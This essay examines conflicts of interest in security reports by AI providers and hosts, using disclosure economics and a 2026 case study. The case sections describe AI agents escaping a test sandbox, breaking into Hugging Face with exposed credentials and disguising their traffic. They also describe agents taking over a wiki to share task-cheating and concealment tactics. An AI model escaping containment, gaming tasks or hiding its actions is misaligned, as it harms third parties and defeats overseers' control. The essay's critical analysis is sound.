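# Conflicts of interest in security reports written by AI providers and model hosts

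## Who writes AI security reports and what they stand to gain

Most public reports about AI security come from the companies whose systems they describe. Some of these companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are providers, which develop AI models or offer them to users. Others are hosts, which store or run their own or other people's models on their platforms. Hosts include Hugging Face, a site where researchers and firms download models and data, and Amazon's cloud business. When a hacker breaks into such a company, a model escapes from a test, or criminals use a chatbot to write malicious software, the company's own staff usually write the account that customers, journalists and officials rely on.

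Staff at AI providers and model hosts who write security reports have seen the evidence, so their reports are worth reading. But their employer decides what to publish, and it may lose customers or face a lawsuit if a report makes it look bad. That combination is a conflict of interest. People often use the term as an insult, but it has a milder and more exact meaning.

### What a conflict of interest is

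A careful definition of conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long had financial ties to drug companies. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or reputation, will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anyone, so finding one is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional".

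Anyone can establish a conflict of interest from public facts about who wrote a report and who employs them. Bias, by contrast, is a slant in the finished text, and showing it requires comparing the report with other evidence. A report is dishonest if its author knew that a statement was false or that an omission would mislead, so showing dishonesty requires evidence of what the author knew.

Writers' motives often don't match how complete or accurate their reports are. A company with strong reasons to hide a breach may still describe it fully. The committee pointed out that people can be influenced without being aware of it, so even an honest engineer may slant an account. A report may also be incomplete because the company lacks information. When Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that an AI system had broken into its servers, it did not name the model because it did not know which one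 was responsible.

According to the committee, the author's position matters because outsiders mostly can't judge each report on its merits. They have no way to inspect motives, and the few people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

This carries over well to AI companies, except that their security staff haven't promised to put the public first, the way a doctor promises to put patients first by taking the job. Their employer also has every right to look after itself. Still, the companies claim a public purpose, and it seems fair to hold them to a purpose they chose themselves. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, for example, described the company's past disclosures as a way to inform researchers, policymakers and the general public.

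### Four kinds of report

In a breach disclosure, a company tells users what an intruder reached and what to do about it, often before it has finished investigating. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) in the same week that it detected the July intrusion. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company was still checking whether customer data was affected, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

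A post-mortem comes later and explains what happened and why. The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a group of AI agents running on models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI later published a technical report on the models involved, its response and the lessons it drew for security.

Threat intelligence reports describe attackers, their methods and their targets. Anthropic's 2025 report on an AI-run espionage campaign is one example. According to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page, its team looks for suspicious activity on Claude, Anthropic's model, investigates it, identifies the people behind it where the evidence allows, and bans their accounts. The team then shares what it has learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", so Anthropic decides what counts as relevant.

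The remaining kind of report covers what the model itself can do to other people's software, or how its own safeguards fail. Anthropic's security claims for its model Mythos are an example. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to them in comments that the institute reposted. She said Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or given false-positive rates, so nobody could tell how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. Another commentator, Henry Ajder, thought the claims were substantial and not for show.

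Such claims can also mislead through emphasis, even when every number is correct. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines Anthropic's published report on its tests of two later models. The card included a finding by the UK government's AI testing institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The Norwegian reviewers complained that the card presented the model as better than such evidence allowed.

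Companies also decide which flaws get a public entry. OpenAI assigns numbers to flaws in its own products for the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities. Its policy excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and flaws found by its standard internal security processes.

### Who holds the records

To check any of these reports, an outsider would want the logs from the company's machines and the transcripts of each model run, which record the model's actions and often its written reasoning. The outsider would also want the model itself and data about the customers whose accounts or files were involved. Normally, only the company has all of this.

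Hugging Face worked from a log of more than 17,000 events, which it analysed on its own infrastructure partly to keep stolen credentials from leaving its systems. OpenAI described the model that carried out most of the July break-in as an "internal-only research model", so outsiders cannot run it to check whether it behaves as OpenAI described. Claims about misuse are similarly hard for outsiders to check. Only the providers can see how attackers use their models, as analysts at Forrester, a research firm that advises corporate security chiefs, wrote in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*.

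Governments are not much better placed to check the companies' claims. LawAI, a legal research group, describes a major gap between what the companies understand and what governments understand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, assumes that auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information.

AI providers do not always have a monopoly on the evidence, because the target of an attack may have records too. In July, Hugging Face had the record of what the intruder did, while OpenAI had the intruding model. Models also sometimes leave traces in public. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took over a disused German wiki for programmers. OpenAI did not control the site's edit history, from which four researchers later rebuilt the deleted pages, according to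 SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

### What the authors stand to gain

A company that reports a breach usually has an incentive to play it down, which is what people tend to expect of a self-interested report. A company that reports on a powerful model, or on a foreign attacker it caught, may instead gain by making the story bigger.

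Legal liability is the clearest reason for a company to say little, because opposing lawyers can use anything it admits in public. Legal action can also begin quickly. After the July break-in, 15 US states demanded the preservation of evidence and California's attorney general reportedly opened an investigation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

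Keeping customers matters as much to these companies. A model host's users want to hear that the files they download are clean, and the host will say so near the top of its report if it can. Reports on misuse also follow a reassuring pattern. As Forrester's analysts describe it, the provider detected the activity, intervened, stopped it and added guardrails. Such reports can only describe misuse that somebody caught.

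A company that sells AI also has a reason to welcome a story in which its product seems alarmingly capable. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) collected reactions to OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and also thought it underplayed the seriousness of what OpenAI had done. Both can be true, because an announcement can make a model seem more impressive while playing down the company's own role. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, imagined a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container, and said nobody would admire the chemistry. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said that if he had committed felony hacking,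 his press release would have been written by lawyers, not his marketing team. If he read the announcement correctly, OpenAI's interest in marketing outweighed its fear of liability.

OpenAI's later explanation was less flattering to itself. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that a further batch of misbehaviour by its models was due both to the models improving faster than expected and to things the company could change internally.

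Selling security products is a narrower interest, and good advice can serve it. After the break-in, Martin reported for the news site The Record, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a "trusted access program" that let it use OpenAI's models without the restrictive safety filters. This helped the victim and also advertised the models. Commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company therefore used an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, and advised other defenders to have one ready. Hugging Face's business is hosting such models. The advice may well be sound, and the company added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

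Reports can also influence regulation. Forrester's analysts say one benefit to providers of publishing cases of abuse is showing that they can regulate themselves. Chen said OpenAI hoped its disclosures would inform "shared standards and regulations". Governments also pay for this sort of information. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contracts of up to $200 million each under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to supply the US military with forecasts of AI risks, among much else. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics. A company that sells such information has some reason to conclude that foreign adversaries are highly capable. But alarm can also lead to stricter rules, so whether a company's interest in regulation encourages it to emphasize threats or play them down depends on the rules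 it wants.

A security report about a competitor's model can harm that competitor's business. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive. Pollard, an analyst at Forrester, traced the directive to a bypass of the models' safeguards. The case shows how much commercial harm the finding of a single flaw can do, but it is not evidence of why anyone would write such a report.

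Victims can also gain from what a report emphasizes, because public attention to the attacker may draw attention away from the weaknesses that let the attacker in. Hugging Face had disclosed two such weaknesses in its data-processing system. A victim can therefore benefit from openness and still be right to ask for it. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" after the attack, according to Kelly in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

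### What pushes the other way

When the victim of a security incident publishes its own account, the company responsible finds it harder to stay silent. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. By 29 July Hugging Face had published a long technical account. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two companies' reports unfavorably for OpenAI.

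People inside a company sometimes tell reporters what it has not made public, as the German wiki affair showed. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September 2026) reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site, where they swapped tactics for cheating on tasks and hiding their behaviour. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Four said that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false and said that it had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. Anonymous sources may hold grudges, so their claims deserve the same caution as a press office's. But OpenAI confirmed the central fact the day after the article appeared, when it acknowledged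 that it had not made the episode public.

OpenAI published its reporting framework eleven days later, along with six more incidents. According to Fried and Sabin, the company will report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases involving other companies will take longer. Employees who want an incident disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them. The framework is voluntary and OpenAI wrote the criteria, but it gives outsiders deadlines to hold the company to.

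Where a law applies, legal penalties encourage companies to be candid, though often only with officials. The Next Web notes that the European code of practice OpenAI signed gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and that the report goes to regulators, not the public. Penalties can also make companies less candid. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that rules that discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry knowing less.

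Finally, a company that expects to publish another report next year wants readers to believe that one too. The medical committee observed that public confidence, once undermined, may be difficult to restore. Concern for its future credibility restrains a company only if readers eventually find out what happened. Economists have used models and experiments to study how strong this restraint is.

### Good reasons to leave things out

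Some gaps in a report are unrelated to self-interest. A full description of an unrepaired flaw helps the next attacker. When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, its policy is to tell the maker privately and, by default, keep the flaws off public trackers. Logs contain other people's secrets, such as passwords, customer files and private chatbot conversations, which is one reason for a company to contact affected customers directly, as Hugging Face promised to do. Police may not want a suspect to learn what they know. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and when Combs asked the FBI whether OpenAI had been in touch, it declined to comment.

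The medical committee would call some of these cases conflicts of obligation, in which two real duties clash and neither clearly outranks the other. Its example is a doctor who must weigh the confidentiality of a patient with a contagious disease against the safety of someone the patient might harm. A company that withholds a victim's name is in roughly that position, while one that withholds an embarrassing date is not, but the two can look identical from outside. According to Fried and Sabin's summary, OpenAI's framework allows "security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations" to delay the details of an incident, and "legal" could cover either a police request or a lawyer's worries. The two kinds of company become easier to tell apart after engineers repair the flaw and the police close the case, because a company whose reason was genuine can then publish what it left out.

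### Khlaaf's charge and Forrester's reply

Khlaaf has objected to self-reporting beyond the Mythos case. Commenting on the Pentagon contracts, she told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and that the public would be better off relying on independent assessment. She called it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let AI companies take over decisions about risk when lives are at stake. In her view, the companies' forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and were skewed towards risks the companies benefit from stressing, such as an AI arms race.

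She is clearly right that a conflict exists under the medical committee's definition, and saying so doesn't accuse anyone at the companies of wrongdoing. Her separate point about democracy concerns who gets to decide, and it would hold even if every company report were accurate. Her claim that the forecasts are skewed does need evidence, but in that article she names the themes she distrusts without giving an example of a forecast that proved wrong.

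Forrester's analysts acknowledge that provider reports are marketing but recommend reading them anyway. They were writing about the security profession's split reaction to Anthropic's espionage report, which some practitioners had dismissed as noise. The analysts argue that such cynicism creates blind spots, because the reports contain evidence of early attempts at autonomous attacks that nobody would otherwise have. Much of what providers have published is also probably less dramatic than pure hype would be. As the analysts point out, it shows attackers mostly using AI to do familiar things faster, such as phishing and writing malware.

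Forrester is too lenient on AI companies when it complains that critics expect them to write to the standard of the best security vendors. A defender who wants to search a network for the same attacker needs indicators of compromise (technical traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints) whoever wrote the report. Forrester, which sells its advice to security chiefs, also tells them to use the reports as "ammo" for bigger budgets, so alarming reports suit some readers as well as the companies that write them.

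Khlaaf and Forrester disagree less than they seem to, and one can accept both views. Forrester's analysts think the report is worth reading because the provider sees evidence that others cannot, while Khlaaf thinks the provider should not be the judge because it has a stake in the result. OpenAI has moved partway towards Khlaaf's position. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company said in September that decisions about how AI should advance must rest on evidence that people outside the leading labs can examine. By that rule, a breach report that the victim can confirm from its own logs deserves far more weight than a claim about a model that nobody outside the company can run.

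## What theory and experiments show about self-reporting

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently explained why a seller with something to hide might still tell the whole truth, a result economists call unraveling. It mostly doesn't hold for AI companies. If it did, readers would hardly need to worry about conflicts of interest, because a company that kept quiet would only hurt itself. Readers can use the reasons it fails to judge which parts of a security report deserve trust.

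### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three apples", but he can't lie, because a buyer can open the box afterwards and count.

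A seller whose box holds 100 apples will say so, since silence would earn him a lower price. Buyers can then conclude that a silent seller has at most 99. A seller with 99 now gains by speaking up too, which leaves silent sellers with at most 98, and the reasoning continues until buyers assume that a silent seller's box is empty. Being vague doesn't help the seller either. A buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

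Grossman deliberately modeled a seller who has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, so neither competition nor reputation keeps the seller honest. Even so, in his model a law against lying is enough to make the seller disclose, and a law requiring disclosure adds nothing.

In a breach, the customer files that the intruder did not touch take the place of the apples. A company that lost no files says so, a company that lost a few reports how many, and readers assume that a company that says nothing lost everything.

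### Where the argument fails for AI companies

The argument holds only if somebody can easily check the claims afterwards. Grossman's example of a claim that fails this test is a doctor's statement that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. A company's statement that it contained an incident quickly is similarly hard to check. Other statements are precise enough to check, but only against the company's logs.

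*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate the risks of models it uses only in-house if no outsider can check. But it argues that the incentive to mislead is weak, because published reports give regulators a written record to use if the claims later turn out to be false. This seems too hopeful for internal models, since a written record deters a company only if it expects somebody to discover the truth.

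Buyers must also know that the seller has counted, and AI companies often haven't finished counting incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A reader who hears nothing about a particular incident can't tell whether the company is hiding it, is still investigating it or never noticed it. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) coded 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules, but declined to estimate how common such behaviour is because the record contains only what somebody observed and disclosed.

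A company can even benefit from not investigating, because it can then truthfully say it knows of no further damage. This matters in the German wiki affair, where some OpenAI staff reportedly resisted a wider investigation, though this is disputed.

Apple buyers also agree that more apples are better, but readers of AI security reports want different things. News that a model can break into a well-defended network may impress an investor and alarm a regulator. So when the company is silent, readers have no single worst case to assume.

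Finally, Grossman assumed that disclosure costs nothing. For a company that expects a lawsuit, it can cost a great deal.

### Findings that nobody writes down

American law lets a company keep some documents from the people who sue it. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and can extend to consultants the lawyer hires to help. A related rule, work-product immunity, protects material that lawyers or their consultants produce because they expect litigation. Companies therefore often have a law firm hire the technical investigators after a breach. CrowdStrike, the security firm that OpenAI retained through lawyers after the July break-in, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

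*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. It found that law firms increasingly tell investigators to write no final report. Lawyers also often tell investigators not to recommend better defences, insist on investigation firms that don't know the client's network well, and refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. The same researchers' Lawfare article, *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*, adds that some lawyers keep the findings even from the client's own IT staff, in case sharing them leads a court to decide that the report served a business purpose and not a legal one.

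In 2019 a thief took the personal data of 100 million customers of the bank Capital One, and a federal court later ordered the bank to give its forensic report to the customers suing it. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), lawyers responded by restricting written reports even more. One law firm, quoted in Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*, suggested on its blog that companies consider having no investigative report. The pressure to limit written reports has probably grown since then. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire*, a law firm's advice to clients, describes a 2025 Australian ruling against the insurer Medibank and a series of American cases that have steadily narrowed the legal privilege protecting such reports.

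Interviews suggest that a post-mortem may also be thin because the missing analysis was never written down, though they can't establish how many investigations end without a report. Schwarcz and his co-authors propose protecting incident response material whether or not a lawyer ran the response, and in exchange requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence. This seems sensible because it would remove the reason for not writing things down.

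Bigger penalties for silence might not work as well. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) modelled a seller who owes buyers damages if he is caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or his chance of being caught increases. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. Readers of breach reports rarely get such compensation, so the result may not apply to them, but it is a reason not to assume that harsher penalties always produce more candour.

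### How far a sentence should move a reader

Silence may be hard to interpret, but readers can still weigh the sentences that a company does publish. What matters is how much more likely the company was to publish a sentence if it is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, puts this as a multiplication:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of the sentence if true ÷ chance of the sentence if false)

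Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 AI companies suffer a breach and that the intruder takes customer data from 300 of them. Each company then publishes either a reassurance, "We have found no evidence that customer data was taken", or an admission that the intruder took it. Of the 700 companies whose data is safe, 693 publish the reassurance and seven wrongly announce a theft. Of the 300 that lost data, 60 admit it and 240 publish the reassurance. Some of the 240 may be lying, but others have incomplete logs or haven't searched very hard.

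| What the reader knows (invented numbers) | Companies that lost data | Companies that did not | Chance that data was taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that there was a breach | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The company published the reassurance | 240 | 693 | 26% |
| The company published the admission | 60 | 7 | 90% |

The reassurance lowers the reader's estimate of the probability that the company lost data only slightly, from 30% to 26%, because most companies publish it whether or not they lost data. If every company published it, the estimate should not change. The admission is 20 times as likely from a company that lost data as from one that didn't, so it raises the estimate from 30% to 90%.

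Now suppose the victims have their own logs and could expose a false reassurance, so only 30 of the 300 companies that lost data publish one. Of the 723 companies that now give the reassurance, 30 lost data, so the chance that a company giving it had a theft falls to 4%. The reassurance has become good evidence because the victims could contradict it, even though its wording and the companies' motives are unchanged.

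An admission deserves this much weight only if it hurts the company, and admitting that a model is alarmingly capable may help sales. An admission also supports only the fact admitted, so a company that admits a small mistake hasn't shown that the rest of its report is complete.

### Victims that threat reports leave out

A collection of accurate reports could still mislead through the choice of cases. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined this problem in the older business of commercial threat intelligence. Security firms sell protection and detailed private reports, and they publish some findings for free to attract customers. Charities, activists and journalists can rarely afford these services, so the researchers expected the free reports to cover few attacks on them.

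One study examined 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 by security firms and 71 by independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (4%) made it their main subject. Eight tracked the targeted use of commercial spyware. Over roughly the same period, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the number of countries with spyware infrastructure grew from 12 to 51.

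The low share alone doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows what share of all attacks targets civil society. Security firms may also see little of what happens on networks they aren't paid to protect. The researchers acknowledge that independent centres have a slant of their own, towards civil society, and that counting reports can't establish a cause.

Their evidence on APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors tie to Russian military intelligence, is more telling. One security firm's analysis of a 2016 campaign by the group found that 36% of targets belonged to civil society, second only to the military. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two made it a priority. Most public reports left these victims out even though at least one firm had seen them.

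AI providers are in a somewhat different position because they can see attackers who use their models against any victim, rich or poor. But they too choose which cases to publish, and they see little of what people do with a rival's model or with an open-weight model on their own computers. Counts of attackers' nationalities in Anthropic's or OpenAI's reports therefore partly reflect which cases the company chose to publish.

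### How complete AI companies' own accounts are

Outsiders seldom have the records to check a breach report for gaps, so Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied public documents. The large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. When a company revises its framework, it often publishes a summary of the changes. Zhu compared old and new versions commitment by commitment, then checked whether a reader of the company's summary would have learned of each change.

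The study covered 710 commitments in 12 pairs of successive versions. Eight of those pairs came with a summary, and they contained 392 substantive changes. Under a strict standard, which required the summary to reveal what changed and in which direction, 64% of these changes went unidentified. Under a lenient standard, which also accepted a vague mention of the general topic, 30% went unidentified. So for about a third of the changes, the summary mentioned the general topic but readers had to find the change themselves.

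Companies' summaries were also less likely to identify changes that reflected badly on the company. By the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one, and the rate was higher for weakening changes in seven of the eight pairs. Google DeepMind, for instance, dropped the example of a twofold speed-up from one of its danger thresholds while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI's 12-item list of changes did not mention that a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access had become discretionary. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, whose summary failed to identify 58 of 86 changes. xAI published no summary for any of its four revisions.

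Zhu does not infer a motive. People who write summaries may be more interested in the new rules than in the ones they dropped. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because readers disagreed about when a vague mention counts as a proper announcement. No human coded the documents independently of Zhu, and the models that helped with the coding were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. The results show no obvious favour towards Anthropic.

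The study is relevant to security reports because the companies left things out even though anyone could have caught the omissions by comparing two public documents. Unraveling requires readers who check, and apparently few did. Breach reports may be better than framework summaries, because companies probably take more care over them, or worse, because companies have more to lose and outsiders have no earlier version to compare.

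*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying incident reporting. It matches AI incidents from public databases with the filings that US-listed companies must make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the company never disclosed that type of risk in either period. That share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies mostly disclose general warnings, and they reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%).

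That last figure excludes blog posts and other public statements, and incidents too small to matter to investors don't belong in a filing. The study also leaves out private companies, which is a large gap because the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Still, the study suggests that companies under a legal duty backed by liability can issue many warnings about possible problems while disclosing very few actual incidents.

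*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although part of the fall may come from new questions and a different set of companies. IBM scored 95, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. If readers treated silence as bad news, these companies should have hurried to catch up with IBM. The researchers suggest that big developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

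### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

If readers' suspicion doesn't make companies disclose, changing who pays for the report might. The best evidence for this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

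Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

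Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest, which faced the harshest penalties, cut it most.

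The Gujarat lesson most applicable to AI is that formal safeguards did little while the plant picked and paid the auditor, and that the same auditors became far more accurate once their incentives changed. AI companies' reports are mostly even less independent than the old Gujarat audits, because the companies' own staff write them. When outside evaluators are involved, the reports that developers publish with new models often mention them only in general terms and give few details of their methods, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

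The repeat checks are harder to copy, because an engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later with standard equipment, while a break-in by an AI model happens once. Outside reviewers also depend on the company for access to its logs, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated OpenAI's part in the July incident. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Duflo and her colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

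A regulator could still borrow part of the design, for example by having outsiders re-examine the logs from a random fifth of a company's closed incidents. The experiment can't show how well that would work by itself, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They doubt that repeat checks alone would achieve much, since an auditor who hopes to be rehired still gains from a reputation for leniency.

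## Hugging Face's account of the July 2026 break-in

Hugging Face published two accounts of the July 2026 break-in, a short notice on 16 July and a long technical timeline on 27 July. Readers can now compare them with what OpenAI reported from its own records. Both accounts are more accurate than one might expect from a victim writing about itself, though the notice made Hugging Face's defences sound better than they were.

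### The break-in in outline

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that academic researchers had drawn from real flaws in popular software. A model taking the test must turn a reported flaw into a working attack (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally keep its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. It relied on a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the models away from other systems.

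On 8 July, agents running on these models began reaching the public internet through a flaw in the software that supplied the sandbox with code packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test, and they found login credentials that some of its users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used those credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to enter the systems that run its live service.

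When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's August report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source of the intrusion on 21 July.

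### The notice of 16 July

Hugging Face began by calling the intrusion "different from anything we had handled before", because an autonomous AI system had driven it "end to end". This was an inference, because logs can show that software acted faster than a person could, but not whether a person gave the orders. On 20 July, Clem Delangue, the chief executive, still assumed that somebody had given them. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that the company believed it had caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". Hugging Face was right that no human directed the individual steps, but it couldn't be sure at the time.

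On 16 July, the company reported unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to "several credentials", but didn't say how many datasets. "Internal" suggests the company's own data, yet it later said that the intruder had reached five datasets of customer content. It may have meant different datasets on 16 July, or it may not yet have worked out whose these were. "Several credentials" was also vague. The intruder had read a single record containing 136 production keys, according to *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of the later timeline by the Brazilian technology company Intelliway.

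Hugging Face then said it was "still completing" its assessment of whether partner or customer data was affected, which was what most users wanted to know. It promised to contact affected parties "as required", without explaining whether the law or its own judgement would determine when contact was required. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers this the correct level of certainty for a first notice. That seems right, since the only alternatives were to guess or to stay silent for longer.

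Hugging Face's last sentence about damage made two claims. The company said it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that users run on the site). It also said it had "verified clean" its software supply chain, meaning the software it builds and distributes. The second claim is stronger because it reports the result of a check. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a digest by the Italian IT company noze, says Hugging Face compared its published software with the digital fingerprints it should have had.

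Both claims were narrower than a customer might have assumed. "Tampering" doesn't include reading or copying, and "public" doesn't include private files. The company also defined its supply chain as "container images and published packages", which leaves out source code. The agents had read private datasets and downloaded private code.

Hugging Face also wrote that it had analysed the "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. This count is a poor measure of damage to the company's servers. The replay that Hugging Face later published counts 17,613 actions, most of which failed, and noze's daily figures show that 4,914 of them, or 28%, date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents ran any code on the company's production systems. "Full" was also too strong, because in the timeline the company described these as the actions it had been able to recover, using "some of the agent logs"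 from an outside computer that the agents had taken over. The notice's "tens of thousands of automated actions", which Forlini repeated, is more than the log supports.

### What "no evidence" depends on

A company's statement that it found no evidence of an event is reassuring only if the event would have left a trace, the trace survived, and someone looked in the right place and could read it.

The agents had disguised their traffic, and Hugging Face's investigators found only a quarter of the secrets involved when they ran a plain search of the logs, according to noze. They found the rest after working out the disguise. If they had stopped after the first search, they could have truthfully reported no evidence that the agents had touched the other three-quarters.

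Hugging Face ruled out bulk extraction from an internal database using network flow logs, which record how much data travelled where but not what it contained. These logs are good evidence against a large theft but weak evidence against a small one. Dubach points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean "nothing left the environment". OpenAI's report includes some very small thefts, such as an agent that read ten protected rows of a dataset, and a stolen password would involve even less data.

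A search can also miss events before its start date. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, but OpenAI later reported that its agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated work, and had created a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has "no evidence" that this was connected to the July break-in, a claim that deserves the same scrutiny as Hugging Face's.

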